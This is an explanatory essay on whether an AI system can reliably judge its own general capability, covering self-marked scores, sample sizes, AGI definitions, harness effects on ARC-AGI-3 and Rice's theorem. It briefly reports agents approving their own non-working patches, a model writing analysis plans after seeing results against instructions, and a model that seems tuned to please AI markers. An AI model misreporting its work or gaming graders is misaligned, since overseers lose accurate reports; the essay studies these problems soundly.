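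The quality of the tasks was encouraging. Afkanpour and colleagues solved 180 of them by hand and found that o4-mini's own solution was wrong in only eight. When o4-mini checked its solutions, it rejected seven of those eight, along with 14 correct ones. But eight cases are too few to show how reliably it catches errors. The 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong solutions it accepts runs from under 1% to about 53%. Afkanpour and colleagues also noticed that many tasks for the same skill were very similar.

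Other self-testing loops are meant to improve a system rather than measure it, so they need different tasks. In a robotics paper, *Generative Flow on Symbolic Abstractions for Embodiment Capability Discovery* (2026), one comparison method prompts a language model for tasks that the robot cannot do yet but can learn. The prompt describes tasks the robot has already solved as "worthless". Skipping solved tasks makes sense for training, but a record built this way would leave out most of what the robot does well.

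In *SimEX* (2026), a coding agent invents tasks to test a robot's software, picks one systematic weakness and works on it. Repeated cycles can follow a narrow curriculum, so *SimEX* develops several versions of the software in parallel. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) changes the tasks and the models together, merging existing models to make new ones. All these loops may produce more capable systems, but their pass rates are weak evidence of general capability. To measure that, a system would need to draw tasks at random from a list that did not depend on its own strengths or interests, such as a catalogue of the work people do in different professions.

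### Asking a model where it fails

A system could make its tests more informative by testing its own weak points, if it knew where they were. In a side experiment for *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025), Ezra, Weizman and Azaria asked each model to write a multiple-choice question that it would probably get wrong, give the right answer and explain why it expected to fail.

Nearly all the models wrote factual questions that they then answered correctly, including three that had explained why they might fail. A small Llama model asked for the capital of France and said it might choose Berlin. Claude 3.7 Sonnet asked for the exact value of the gravitational constant and said it would have to recall precise digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro asked which "berry" is not a true berry and said everyday usage would mislead it.

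The task is hard because a model that can supply the right answer will usually be able to give it again. One way round this is to multiply two large prime numbers and ask for the primes, since multiplying them is easy but recovering them from the product can be very hard. None of the models did anything of this kind, and none objected that the request was impossible. Ezra and colleagues describe the results through examples and give no counts, so the experiment can't show how often models fail to find their weak points.

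In one test on the main benchmark, models ranked groups of four exam questions by how hard they would find them. Questions a model got wrong counted as harder than those it got right. Among questions with the same result, those that took the model more text to answer counted as harder. Large models put about 70% of pairs of questions in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Reasoning models did no better than the others, at 68.3% against 68.7%. This accuracy is enough to help a system choose harder questions, but too low for it to rely on its choices. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

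Newer evidence also suggests that AI agents have difficulty finding gaps in their own knowledge. *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (2026) tested whether agents in the game Minecraft could work out how something functions and then use what they had learned. The best models succeeded 26% of the time. Most models struggled mainly with applying their knowledge, but for the strongest, the bottleneck was becoming identifying what they did not know, which an agent must be able to do to run its own tests.

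### Limits that move when the task comes back

Models also judge their own limits differently at different times. In *Line of Duty*, Kale and Nadadur (2025) had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each write 450 tasks it considered feasible and 450 it considered infeasible. Tasks could be infeasible because they lacked information, needed too much computation or concerned events after the model's training, among other reasons. The researchers later gave each model 400 of its own feasible tasks and 400 of its infeasible ones, and the model could either answer each task or decline it and give a reason.

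The two judgements agreed on at most 80% of the tasks. For infeasible tasks, the model also had to give the same reason both times, so some disagreements are tasks it rejected twice for different reasons. Kale and Nadadur counted any definite answer, right or wrong, as a sign that the model considered the task feasible. The results therefore show that the model's judgements of its limits changed, but not which judgements were more accurate.

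On tasks about the limits of their skill and computing power, all five models tended to be overconfident. They were more likely to decline a task they had called feasible than to answer one they had called infeasible. The measure shows the direction of this tendency but not its size, so GPT-4o could get the highest possible score for overconfidence even though its judgements agreed on 88% of these tasks.

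In a follow-up experiment reported in *Mirage of Mastery*, Kale and Nadadur (2025) asked each of four models for science, technology, engineering and medicine problems it was sure it could solve, and had it confirm this in a separate prompt. They then altered the problems slightly by replacing some technical terms, translating the instructions into German, French or Spanish, and changing the numbers by about 15%. Of the 408 altered problems each model saw, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rejected 46% as infeasible, Mistral Large 58%, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 79%.

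Kale and Nadadur conclude that the models mistook memorised solutions for an ability to reason. This may be part of the explanation, but the changes could also have broken some of the problems. If every angle in a triangle changes by 15%, for instance, the angles no longer add up to 180 degrees, and a model would be right to reject the problem. The researchers checked only 10% of the tasks by hand. They also did not report how often the models rejected unaltered tasks at the answering stage, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the changes.

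Both experiments are a reason to judge a self-testing system by its attempts at tasks and ignore its opinions about whether it can do them. If a model calls a task feasible on Monday and infeasible on Tuesday, we learn little from either judgement. We learn more from whether its answer was right, provided that someone can mark it reliably.

### What lenient marking does to a score

Kaddour and colleagues' agents tended to approve patches that did not work, which is a serious problem for a system that keeps its own score. Let p be the system's true success rate, a the share of its good work that it accepts, and b the share of its bad work that it accepts. Its self-marked score is then:

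s = p·a + (1 − p)·b

Suppose a system succeeds on 35% of its tasks, as GPT-5.2-Codex did in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, and accepts 90% of its good work and 72% of its bad work. It would give itself a score of 0.35 × 0.90 + 0.65 × 0.72, or about 78%, more than twice the true rate. If it accepted only 45% of its bad work after an instruction to look for bugs, like the one in that experiment, the score would fall to about 61%. The 90% is an assumption, but it is realistic for a judge to reject some good work, as ACD's judge did with a correct formula for the volume of a cone with its top cut off.

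| Bad work accepted | Score if every attempt fails | Score if 35% succeed | Score if every attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72% | 72% | 78% | 90% |
| 45% | 45% | 61% | 90% |
| 0% | 0% | 32% | 90% |

With the most lenient marking, a system that failed every task would still give itself 72%, and one that passed every task would give itself only 90%. An ordinary change in the mix of tasks could shift the score by more than this 18-point difference.

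If the system knew a and b, it could recover the true rate by rearranging the formula:

p = (s − b) / (a − b)

For the first row, (0.783 − 0.72) / (0.90 − 0.72) gives the correct value, 0.35. But the correction is sensitive to small errors when a and b are close. If the system believed it accepted 70% of its bad work when the real figure was 72%, it would estimate its success rate at about 42%. With the stricter marking in the second row, the same two-point error would make the estimate about 38%. Stricter marking therefore helps even if the score is still too high, because the score then gives more information about the true success rate.

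The system can't learn a and b from its own marks, because it would need to know which of its accepted answers were wrong. Outside markers can estimate this by re-marking a sample. Suppose the system has marked 10,000 attempts and accepted 7,830. People re-mark 100 of the accepted attempts, chosen at random, and find that 40 are good. They do the same with 100 of the rejected attempts and find that 16 are good. The corrected success rate is 0.783 × 0.40 + 0.217 × 0.16, or about 35%.

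In this example, the system's 10,000 marks add very little to the estimate, because its accepted work is not much better than its rejected work. If people ignored those marks and checked 200 of the system's attempts at random, they would also get an estimate of about 35%, with a margin of error of seven points either way. But they need to check only 200 attempts out of 10,000, which could matter a great deal where human time is short. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code. The sample must be random, because if the system picks the attempts for people to check, their marks no longer represent the rest.

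A sample of 200 gives one overall figure, which could hide complete failure in a few fields. People would have to mark 40,000 attempts to get the same precision for each of 200 kinds of work.

### How many passes are enough

Even perfect marking leaves uncertainty if there are too few tests. Suppose a system passes 20 tasks out of 20 in one kind of work. If its true failure rate is f, the chance of this result is (1 − f)²⁰. That chance falls to 5% when f is about 14%, so we can be 95% confident only that the system fails no more than about one task in seven.

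| Passes in a row, with no failures | Highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

To rule out a failure rate above 5% in each of two hundred kinds of work, a system would need 59 straight passes in each, or 11,800 in all. At ACD's 10 cents a task, setting that many would cost about $1,200, so the number is not a serious obstacle for short written problems. Reaching it would be much harder for jobs that take days, such as running an experiment or fixing a large program.

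If a system set itself 20 tasks in each of two hundred kinds of work, chance alone would produce some misleading results. A system that failed 14% of the time in every kind of work could expect to score 20 out of 20 in about ten of them.

The calculation also assumes that the tasks are independent, but self-written tasks often are not. Suppose the 20 tasks are four problems in five versions each, and the system either passes or fails all five versions of a problem. Passing all 20 tasks then counts as only four independent passes, which are compatible with a failure rate of up to 53%. The similar tasks that Afkanpour and colleagues found therefore reduce the effective sample size as well as the coverage.

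### Work that a computer can check

Some kinds of work can be checked without relying on the system's opinion. A computer can run a program against a set of tests, and a proof checker such as Lean can verify each step of a formal proof. A sound proof checker brings b in the marking formula, the share of bad work accepted, close to zero. Any error in the score then makes it too low, as in the bottom row of the first table, and the system can trust its passes without waiting for a person.

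However, a mechanical check settles only the question as stated. A proof can be valid even if the formal statement differs from what the mathematician meant, so Khaitan and colleagues had to set aside conjectures that could be answered through a loophole in the wording. Program tests leave larger gaps. If a system overlooks part of a program when it writes a patch, as in Kaddour and colleagues' library catalogue example, it will probably overlook the same part when it writes the test, and the patch will pass.

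Reviewing a lease has no equivalent check, so the system's blind spots can carry over into its marking. Afkanpour and colleagues suggest statistically combining the marks of a panel of different models, giving more weight to the reliable models. This would remove errors that only one model makes, but not errors that the panel shares, like the wrong forecasts that Kaddour and colleagues' three models agreed on.

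Real-world outcomes eventually show whether some of this work was good. A chemistry experiment gives a result, and a bad contract clause may lead to a dispute. A system could use such outcomes to check its earlier marks, but it would have to wait for them as people do. Its speed advantage is greatest in programming and mathematics, where it can collect thousands of reliable results quickly.

### Claude's ratings of Claude's work

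In September 2026, Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, a large practical example of models rating the work of models. The index estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its Claude models do. The ratings use a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. In *AI is now building AI*, Raj writes that AI "leads" at AL4, meaning it can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

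According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then researched how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. By August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI at least does large parts of the work under close direction, but none was at AL5.

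The tasks are a better sample than those in ACD, which a model invented, because they came from work the company needed. But they cover only AI research at one company, and the index measures how much of the work Claude did rather than how often its work was good. The records may also omit some human contributions, such as corrections made in conversation.

Marking is the weaker part, because rating errors could inflate the index. Suppose Claude truly led 20% of the work, and the rater recognised 90% of those cases but also wrongly put 10% of the rest at AL4. The index would then be 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.10, which is exactly 26%. February's figure of under 1% is some evidence against this, because a rater with that error rate would have reported about 10%. This holds only if Anthropic rated both months in the same way. The evidence is also weaker if most mistakes involve tasks on the border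 between AL3 and AL4, since there may have been far fewer of those in February.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* notes that Anthropic describes the index as a prototype. The company stresses that Claude is not fully autonomous in any area it measured, and it plans to bring in outside evaluators. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that they will have access to internal systems and data comparable to that of employees. The evaluators could re-rate a random sample of the tasks and estimate the rater's errors, as in the marking example.

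## From success on tasks to a verdict of general capability

Suppose a system has attempted tasks in two hundred kinds of work, outside markers have confirmed its results, and it knows which kinds it does as well as a competent professional. To reach a verdict on whether its ability is general, it still has to make several choices that its results don't settle: which kinds of work belong on the list, how much each one counts, how many it must pass and what level is a pass.

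Changing only the weight given to each kind of work can reverse the verdict. Suppose the system reaches professional level in 150 of the 200 kinds of work. If every kind counts equally, the system can do 75% of the work, which is "most" of it. But if the kinds are weighted by hours, and professionals spend 60% of their working time on the other 50, the system can do only 40%.

Success on individual tasks also doesn't guarantee success on whole jobs, which combine many tasks. Suppose a job has 20 steps and the system gets each one right 95% of the time. If the steps are independent and it can't correct mistakes later, it completes the job about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). The system could therefore judge each of its skills correctly and still misjudge whether it can do jobs that need them all.

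### Definitions that give different verdicts

OpenAI's charter, as quoted in a Business Standard article on the company's model GPT-6 Astra, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition weights tasks by their economic value. It also requires autonomy, so a model that needs a person to direct every action doesn't qualify, however good its work is.

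*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) starts from human psychology instead. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from over a century of statistical work on human ability tests. Its framework has ten domains, each worth ten points, and a system counts as AGI at 100%.

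| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

In August 2026, the project's website still gave scores for only these two models, so Hendrycks and colleagues have published none for current systems. GPT-5's score of zero for storing new memories is the most relevant here, because a system needs a record of its results to judge its overall ability.

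The total can also hide a gap of this kind. A system with full marks in nine domains and none in memory would score 90%, which looks close to success. Hendrycks and colleagues require 100%, so they would not declare such a system AGI, but a system that used 90% as its threshold would miss a complete inability in one domain.

A system could meet the charter's standard but not the ten-domain framework's, or the reverse. A well-educated adult usually can't review a lease, plan a chemistry experiment and audit a company, so a system could score 100% on the framework and still not outperform people at most paid work. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this, and describe their target as human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI. Conversely, a system that began every job with no memory of the last might do most paid work better than people but could never score above 90%.

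The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs the ARC-AGI series of tests, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By this definition, a system's success in two hundred kinds of work is weak evidence of AGI if its training covered them all. Better evidence would be how quickly it learned a kind of work that its training had not covered.

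### A measure that nobody can calculate

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence in 2007 that doesn't refer to people at all. It adds up an agent's success in every environment that a computer program could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which responds to the agent's actions and gives rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. Each environment has a weight of 2^(−K(μ)), so simpler environments count for more. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 30-bit program about one in a billion.

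Nobody can calculate the sum, partly because there are infinitely many environments and partly because no program can calculate K in every case. If one could, we could use it in a second program that goes through all possible environments in order, finds the first one with a K of more than a million bits, and simulates it. The second program might be only a few thousand bits long, yet by the definition of K, no program shorter than a million bits can simulate that environment. This is a contradiction, so the first program can't exist. In practice, researchers can find a short program for an environment, but they have no general way to prove that there isn't a shorter one.

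Researchers can estimate the measure from a sample of environments, but the result then depends on the sample, as with any benchmark. The weights are also a poor fit for professional work. A realistic simulation of a law office would need an extremely long program, so skill at reviewing leases would add almost nothing to the total. The formula also sets no threshold for generality, so even a system that knew its exact score would not know whether to call itself general.

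### Which people, and how well they do

The other definitions all refer to human performance, which a system can't work out from its own results. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3, for example, consists of unfamiliar games without instructions. According to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a set of permitted actions. It has to find out what the objects are, what the actions do and what counts as winning. The score compares the number of actions the agent takes on each level with the number taken by people who are also new to the game.

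A system that completes a game level in 60 actions can't tell from its own play whether that is efficient. ARC Prize can judge this because it has results from people who played the games first. Once those results are public, the system can make the same comparison. The need for a human standard therefore limits a system's ability to judge itself mainly in fields where nobody has measured human performance. For example, if nobody knows how often competent lawyers miss a weak clause in a lease, neither the system nor its evaluators can compare its error rate with the lawyers'.

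A system might try to infer the human level from its training text. Lugoloobi and colleagues' probes suggest that models carry information about which maths problems people find hard. But most published work has been through drafts, corrections and rejections, so a system that compared its first attempt with published work would overestimate the human level. It might underestimate that level if it learned mainly from discussions of people's mistakes.

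The verdict also depends on which people the system is compared with. ARC Prize found that on 96% of levels, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person tested. That shows an advantage over a typical beginner, which is a reasonable standard for an unfamiliar game but a very low one for surgery or tax law.

Some researchers reject the human standard altogether. Dolgikh (2024) argues in *The Trap of Presumed Equivalence* that this standard assumes artificial intelligence will resemble ours because we created it. If the two develop differently, a human scale may measure how closely a system resembles us instead of how capable it is. A language model can also imitate human performance by drawing on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

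Dolgikh proposes checking how evenly a system succeeds across all the situations it can encounter. A system that really understands a relation should cope with slightly distorted wording. In an informal trial, Dolgikh gave a GPT model an unpunctuated question about which of three invented things was smaller, and the model could not interpret it. Dolgikh doesn't present this as a proper measurement, and one trial with a model from 2024 is weak evidence about current ones.

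Succeeding evenly across tasks would not be enough to show general capability, because a pocket calculator succeeds evenly within its tiny range. Dolgikh recognises this and says an assessment must also consider how complex the system's environment is. Someone therefore still has to decide which environments are complex enough to count. The approach could reveal a capable system that works in unfamiliar ways, but it can't establish ability at or near human level, because that requires a comparison with people by definition.

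### One model and two scores

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published results for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a test. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can build on its earlier work. Because the model can keep notes with the Standard harness, Business Standard overstates the difference when it writes that the standard test strips out Astra's memory after every move.

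The two headline figures also come from different levels of reasoning effort. Comparing the harnesses at the same level gives a clearer picture:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The gap is 36 points at maximum effort and 60 at medium. More effort helped a lot with the Standard harness but made almost no difference with the adapter. One likely reason is that a model that loses its reasoning between moves has to redo it each time, and more effort helps it do so.

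The table probably also explains why Astra's reported score changed. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that a draft for journalists gave the score as 98.6%, and the published version gave 99.9%. These are the adapter's scores at maximum and high effort. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, saw the changing figures in OpenAI's launch material as a sign of "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning tests with small changes to get the best result. Publishing the best of several settings does raise a score, but here it could have added only 1.3 points.

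Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown an even larger effect. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that retaining Sol's reasoning and condensing its history had tripled its results. In one game, Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's harness, while no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first.

Zeng and colleagues built a harness in which the model writes the rules of the game as a program, checks the program against everything it has seen so far, and uses it to plan its next moves. On the benchmark's public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% in its ordinary test and 95.35% with this harness, with no change to its parameters. The researchers reported the higher score themselves, and ARC Prize had not verified it. They also reran any game that scored below 80, using more reasoning effort, and kept the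 better result.

That rule inflates scores even if nothing improves. Suppose a model is equally likely to score 50 or 90 on a game, for an average of 70. If it gets a second try whenever it first scores 50, it ends up with 90 three quarters of the time, and the average rises to 80. But this selection effect is unlikely to account for most of an 82-point increase.

Before July, a system that used Sol's parameters and kept an accurate record of its ARC-AGI-3 results would have concluded that it was far below human level. That was true of the system as it then ran, but not of what the same parameters could do with a better harness, the software around the model. A low score in a self-test is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. A high score is also limited evidence, because the model may do worse in a worse harness. A verdict of general capability has to cover a model and its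 harness together, and it needs revising when either changes. An agent that can rewrite its own harness has some advantage in reaching that verdict, because it can try arrangements that its developer hasn't tested.

### What a near-perfect score leaves open

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back in a few years and say that AGI arrived at about this time. He added that "it might be about this model". According to Business Standard, OpenAI did not formally make this claim in its launch materials. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, had gone further in March, saying he thought AGI had effectively arrived.

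ARC Prize, whose test produced Astra's most striking result, declined to draw the same conclusion. Its president, Greg Kamradt, called the model meaningful progress towards generalisation but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". According to Live Science, the foundation had warned from the start that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the test's games are closed and follow fixed rules, unlike most real-world situations.

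This position is consistent with the purpose of the test, since ARC Prize designs its benchmarks to find a gap between AI and people. If people can learn the games and a system can't, the system lacks something that general capability requires. Once the system can learn them, that gap has closed, but others may remain. Someone who treats success as proof of general capability confuses a necessary condition with a sufficient one, as would a system that judged itself by its best benchmark.

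Astra's other results show that gaps remained. OpenAI reported 98% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath problems and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of offensive hacking skill, but 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests business workflows that involve several applications. Astra ranked lower than its predecessor on a test of workplace tasks across 44 occupations, run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.

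A single index can hide such differences. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee breaks down Astra's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Astra led overall with 166, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. It set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. If the index gave enough weight to software engineering, Fable 5.1 would lead overall.

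### "Jagged AGI"

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, uses a definition close to the one in this reference. In his newsletter One Useful Thing, he asked in November 2026 whether Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer, and answered "almost". He calls the model "Jagged AGI" because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He notes that his definition leaves out most jobs because it excludes physical work and dealing with other people.

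Mollick gave the model hard tasks in several fields:

- He asked it to turn a tiny USB keyboard into a games console. It found no public instructions, so it studied the code of two apps that control the keyboard and wrote six working games at the first attempt.
- He asked for a business that would earn $20,000 a year for 20 minutes of his time a month. It compared 22 ideas, read public agendas from 201 local governments, and planned a service that tells equipment sellers about upcoming park and water projects. He would have been impressed by the plan from a team of business students, but he stopped the experiment before the model tried to run the business.
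- He asked it to recreate a famously difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but dull, and the second was too childish. It also interpreted the poems without considering what Auden had said about them.
- He asked for original research in his own field. It estimated that new company registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its registration fee from $50 to $1. Mollick rated the paper above what he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But it ran to 182 pages, because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. It also wrote some of its analysis plans after it had seen earlier results, although he had asked it to register them in advance.

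These are Mollick's impressions of tasks he chose himself, and no human had fully checked the research paper. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Downes (2026) found the demonstrations convincing but couldn't afford to repeat them, so he relied on Mollick's honesty.

The kind of weakness Mollick found matters more for self-recognition than the number. He writes that the main problem is now taste and judgement, rather than simple errors and invented facts. In the Auden project, the model fixed each fault within minutes once he pointed it out, but it did not notice any of them itself. A system with this weakness could produce expert work after feedback and still be unable to tell which of its drafts needed it.

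Anthropic found something similar with Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model with fewer restrictions. Its safety report, quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in tests with teams of specialists. The model was strong at reviewing literature and at computation, but it overestimated how new its small variations on existing work were. A model that mistakes minor variations for discoveries would also overrate its own record as a scientist.

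"Jagged AGI" is also too broad a label to serve as a threshold. Willison (2025) quotes Mollick applying it in April 2025 to OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, which were much weaker models. Mollick said then that people often needed expertise to find out where AI worked and where it didn't. A system would need to find this out about itself to recognise its own general capability.

### Tests on ordinary work

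Mollick chose his tasks partly to see what the model could do at its best. Researchers at Epoch AI tested models on their own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they apply to colleagues (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The experiment covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average.

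That figure doesn't mean the models completed 65% of the tasks. A chart that meets two thirds of its requirements may need ten minutes of correction or have to be redone from scratch. Hong then tested newer models, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the standard for an employee, although two of them led the Epoch Capabilities Index at the time. Eleven tasks from one research organisation can't show how AI would do across most intellectual work, but they show that a model can lead the benchmarks and still fall short at ordinary office work.

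Hong and colleagues give several reasons for such gaps. Benchmark designers often set the difficulty to separate new models from old ones, rather than to compare models with people. They favour tasks that are easy to mark, and developers sometimes train models for the tests. A system that tested itself with published benchmarks would inherit all these biases.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, and its capabilities are also uneven. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that it leads their new benchmark but is poor at software engineering. GDPx has 206 tasks in 11 domains, including chip design, law and biology. Kan and colleagues left out fields such as government and real estate because they wanted to measure work where the best AI models will have the greatest impact. That choice suits investors, but it produces the wrong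 sample for judging general capability, because AI may be weakest in the fields where it has the least impact.

Judging general capability also requires choosing how consistently a system must succeed. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the model answered 62.5% of the questions in a financial analysis test correctly on all five attempts. Its average success rate on a single attempt must lie between 62.5%, if it always failed the remaining questions, and about 91%, if every question were equally hard (0.91⁵ is about 0.625). If competent analysts scored 80%, the model might meet that standard when judged on one attempt but miss it when required to succeed on all five.

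In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi, who collects users' reactions to new models, says the new Astra has very high intelligence and very low wisdom. It solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. It also seems very good at producing work that an AI marker will rate highly. If that impression is right, a version of the model that marked its own tests could give itself excellent marks without being any more useful.

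### A task that defeats every self-prediction

All the difficulties described so far are practical, and a system with better judgement, a fair sample of tasks and a good human baseline could overcome them. Some limits would remain for any system, however capable.

A task could consist of a single question, "Will you pass this task?", which the system must answer yes or no. Answering "yes" fails the task and answering "no" passes it, so either answer is a false prediction. More knowledge or computing time won't help. The system may understand the task completely and see in advance that whatever it answers will be false.

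An observer who keeps a prediction private avoids this difficulty. If the observer knows that the system always answers "no" in such cases, the observer can correctly predict that it will pass. But if the system learns of the prediction and the task rewards it for doing the opposite, the observer, human or not, can't announce a correct prediction either.

Estimating probabilities partly solves this problem. Suppose the system decides to answer at random and, before answering, privately estimates that it has a 50% chance of passing. That estimate is well calibrated, because the system will say "no" half the time and pass only when it does, but its answer to the question will still be wrong every time.

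Weaker versions of the problem could arise in real work. A system may check its work carefully only when it expects to fail, so it may succeed after predicting failure and fail after predicting success. It can avoid this by attaching a condition to its forecast, such as "I will pass if I spend an hour checking", which stays true whether or not it then does the checking.

Self-reference does not in itself prevent self-knowledge. Kleene's second recursion theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation, implies that a program can obtain a full copy of its own instructions and use it. Zhang and colleagues use the theorem to construct a program that simulates itself. They find only "quasi-introspection" in current language models, which show some self-monitoring but no sign of complete access to their own parameters and workings. Even complete access would not solve the task above, because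 if a system tried to find its answer by simulating itself, the simulated copy would start its own simulation, and so on without end.

### Rice's theorem

The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved a more general limit, now called Rice's theorem, in the early 1950s. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given property, if that property depends only on what the program computes and some programs have it while others don't. General capability is such a property if we define it by the answers a program would eventually give.

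The proof relies on Alan Turing's discovery that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will stop or run forever. Turing's argument resembles the self-defeating task. If such an algorithm existed, someone could write a program that runs the algorithm on its own code and then does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts.

To see how Rice's theorem follows, suppose someone has a perfect checker for general capability, and take a program C that is generally capable. For any other program P, we can build a new program, Q, as follows:

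1. Q first runs P and ignores the result.
2. If P stops, Q then behaves exactly like C.

If P stops, Q is generally capable. If P runs forever, Q never reaches the second step, so it never answers anything and isn't capable. We could therefore use the checker's verdict on Q to find out whether P stops. No algorithm can determine this for every program, so there can be no perfect checker.

Rice's theorem applies to human evaluators who follow a fixed procedure as well as to a program that examines itself, because such a procedure is an algorithm. The limit holds however many computers the evaluators use, and even if they have the system's complete code. Philosophers have long debated whether human insight is more than an algorithm. Even if it is, humans would escape the limit only if their insight could give the right verdict on every possible program, and nobody has shown that it can. The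 theorem is therefore no reason to expect either humans or the system to recognise general capability first.

A similar limit applies to systems that improve themselves. Zhang and colleagues prove that no general method can always decide whether a change to such a system is an improvement. The system's developers face the same limit, and test changes on examples instead.

### What these limits allow

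Rice's theorem rules out a method that is right about every program, but it allows a correct verdict on one particular program, or a method that is usually right. It also doesn't cover tests with time limits, because they depend on how long a program takes as well as on what it computes. Anyone can check whether a program passes at least 80% of 1,000 given tasks within an hour each by running it on every task and stopping each run after an hour, which takes at most 1,000 hours. The system can run the same test on itself.

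Nobody can try every possible task, but a random sample can be used to estimate a system's success rate. If a system passes 800 of 1,000 tasks chosen at random from a fixed collection, its true success rate on that collection is probably within about 2.5 percentage points of 80%, whether the collection holds a million tasks or a trillion. The marking still has to be reliable, and the collection has to be representative of the range of possible tasks.

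The self-defeating task affects ordinary forecasts even less, because success at reviewing a lease or planning an experiment doesn't depend on what the system predicts. Suppose one task in 10,000 is built to make the system's prediction false, and the system predicts its results correctly on 95% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is then 94.99%, a drop of about 0.01 percentage points. The overconfidence that researchers have measured in existing models reduces their accuracy far more.

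## How much a system's statement about its own capability proves

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, Greg Brockman told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era". In *AI is now superior to humans*, the technology columnist Goldstuck found this unconvincing from a human and argued that Astra should have taken the reporters' questions itself. That would have been a useful test, because answering unexpected questions well takes ability and reporters could have judged the answers. A bare announcement from Astra that it was generally capable would have proved much less, because a far weaker system can produce the same sentence, as Lewis's bot on Butterflies did.

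How much a system's statement about its own ability proves depends on whether the system would have said something different if its ability had been different. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, compares a model's statements about itself to a recording of someone saying that it is raining. You can't learn today's weather from the recording, however honest the speaker was, because today's weather played no part in producing it. For Šekrst, a model's statement counts as testimony only if its "I" refers to the system producing the sentence and the state it reports helped to produce the sentence.

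Šekrst writes about consciousness, where nobody can check a system's answer independently. Claims about ability are easier to check, because researchers can put the same question to two versions of a model, only one of which has the ability, and see whether the answers differ.

### Where a model's description of itself comes from

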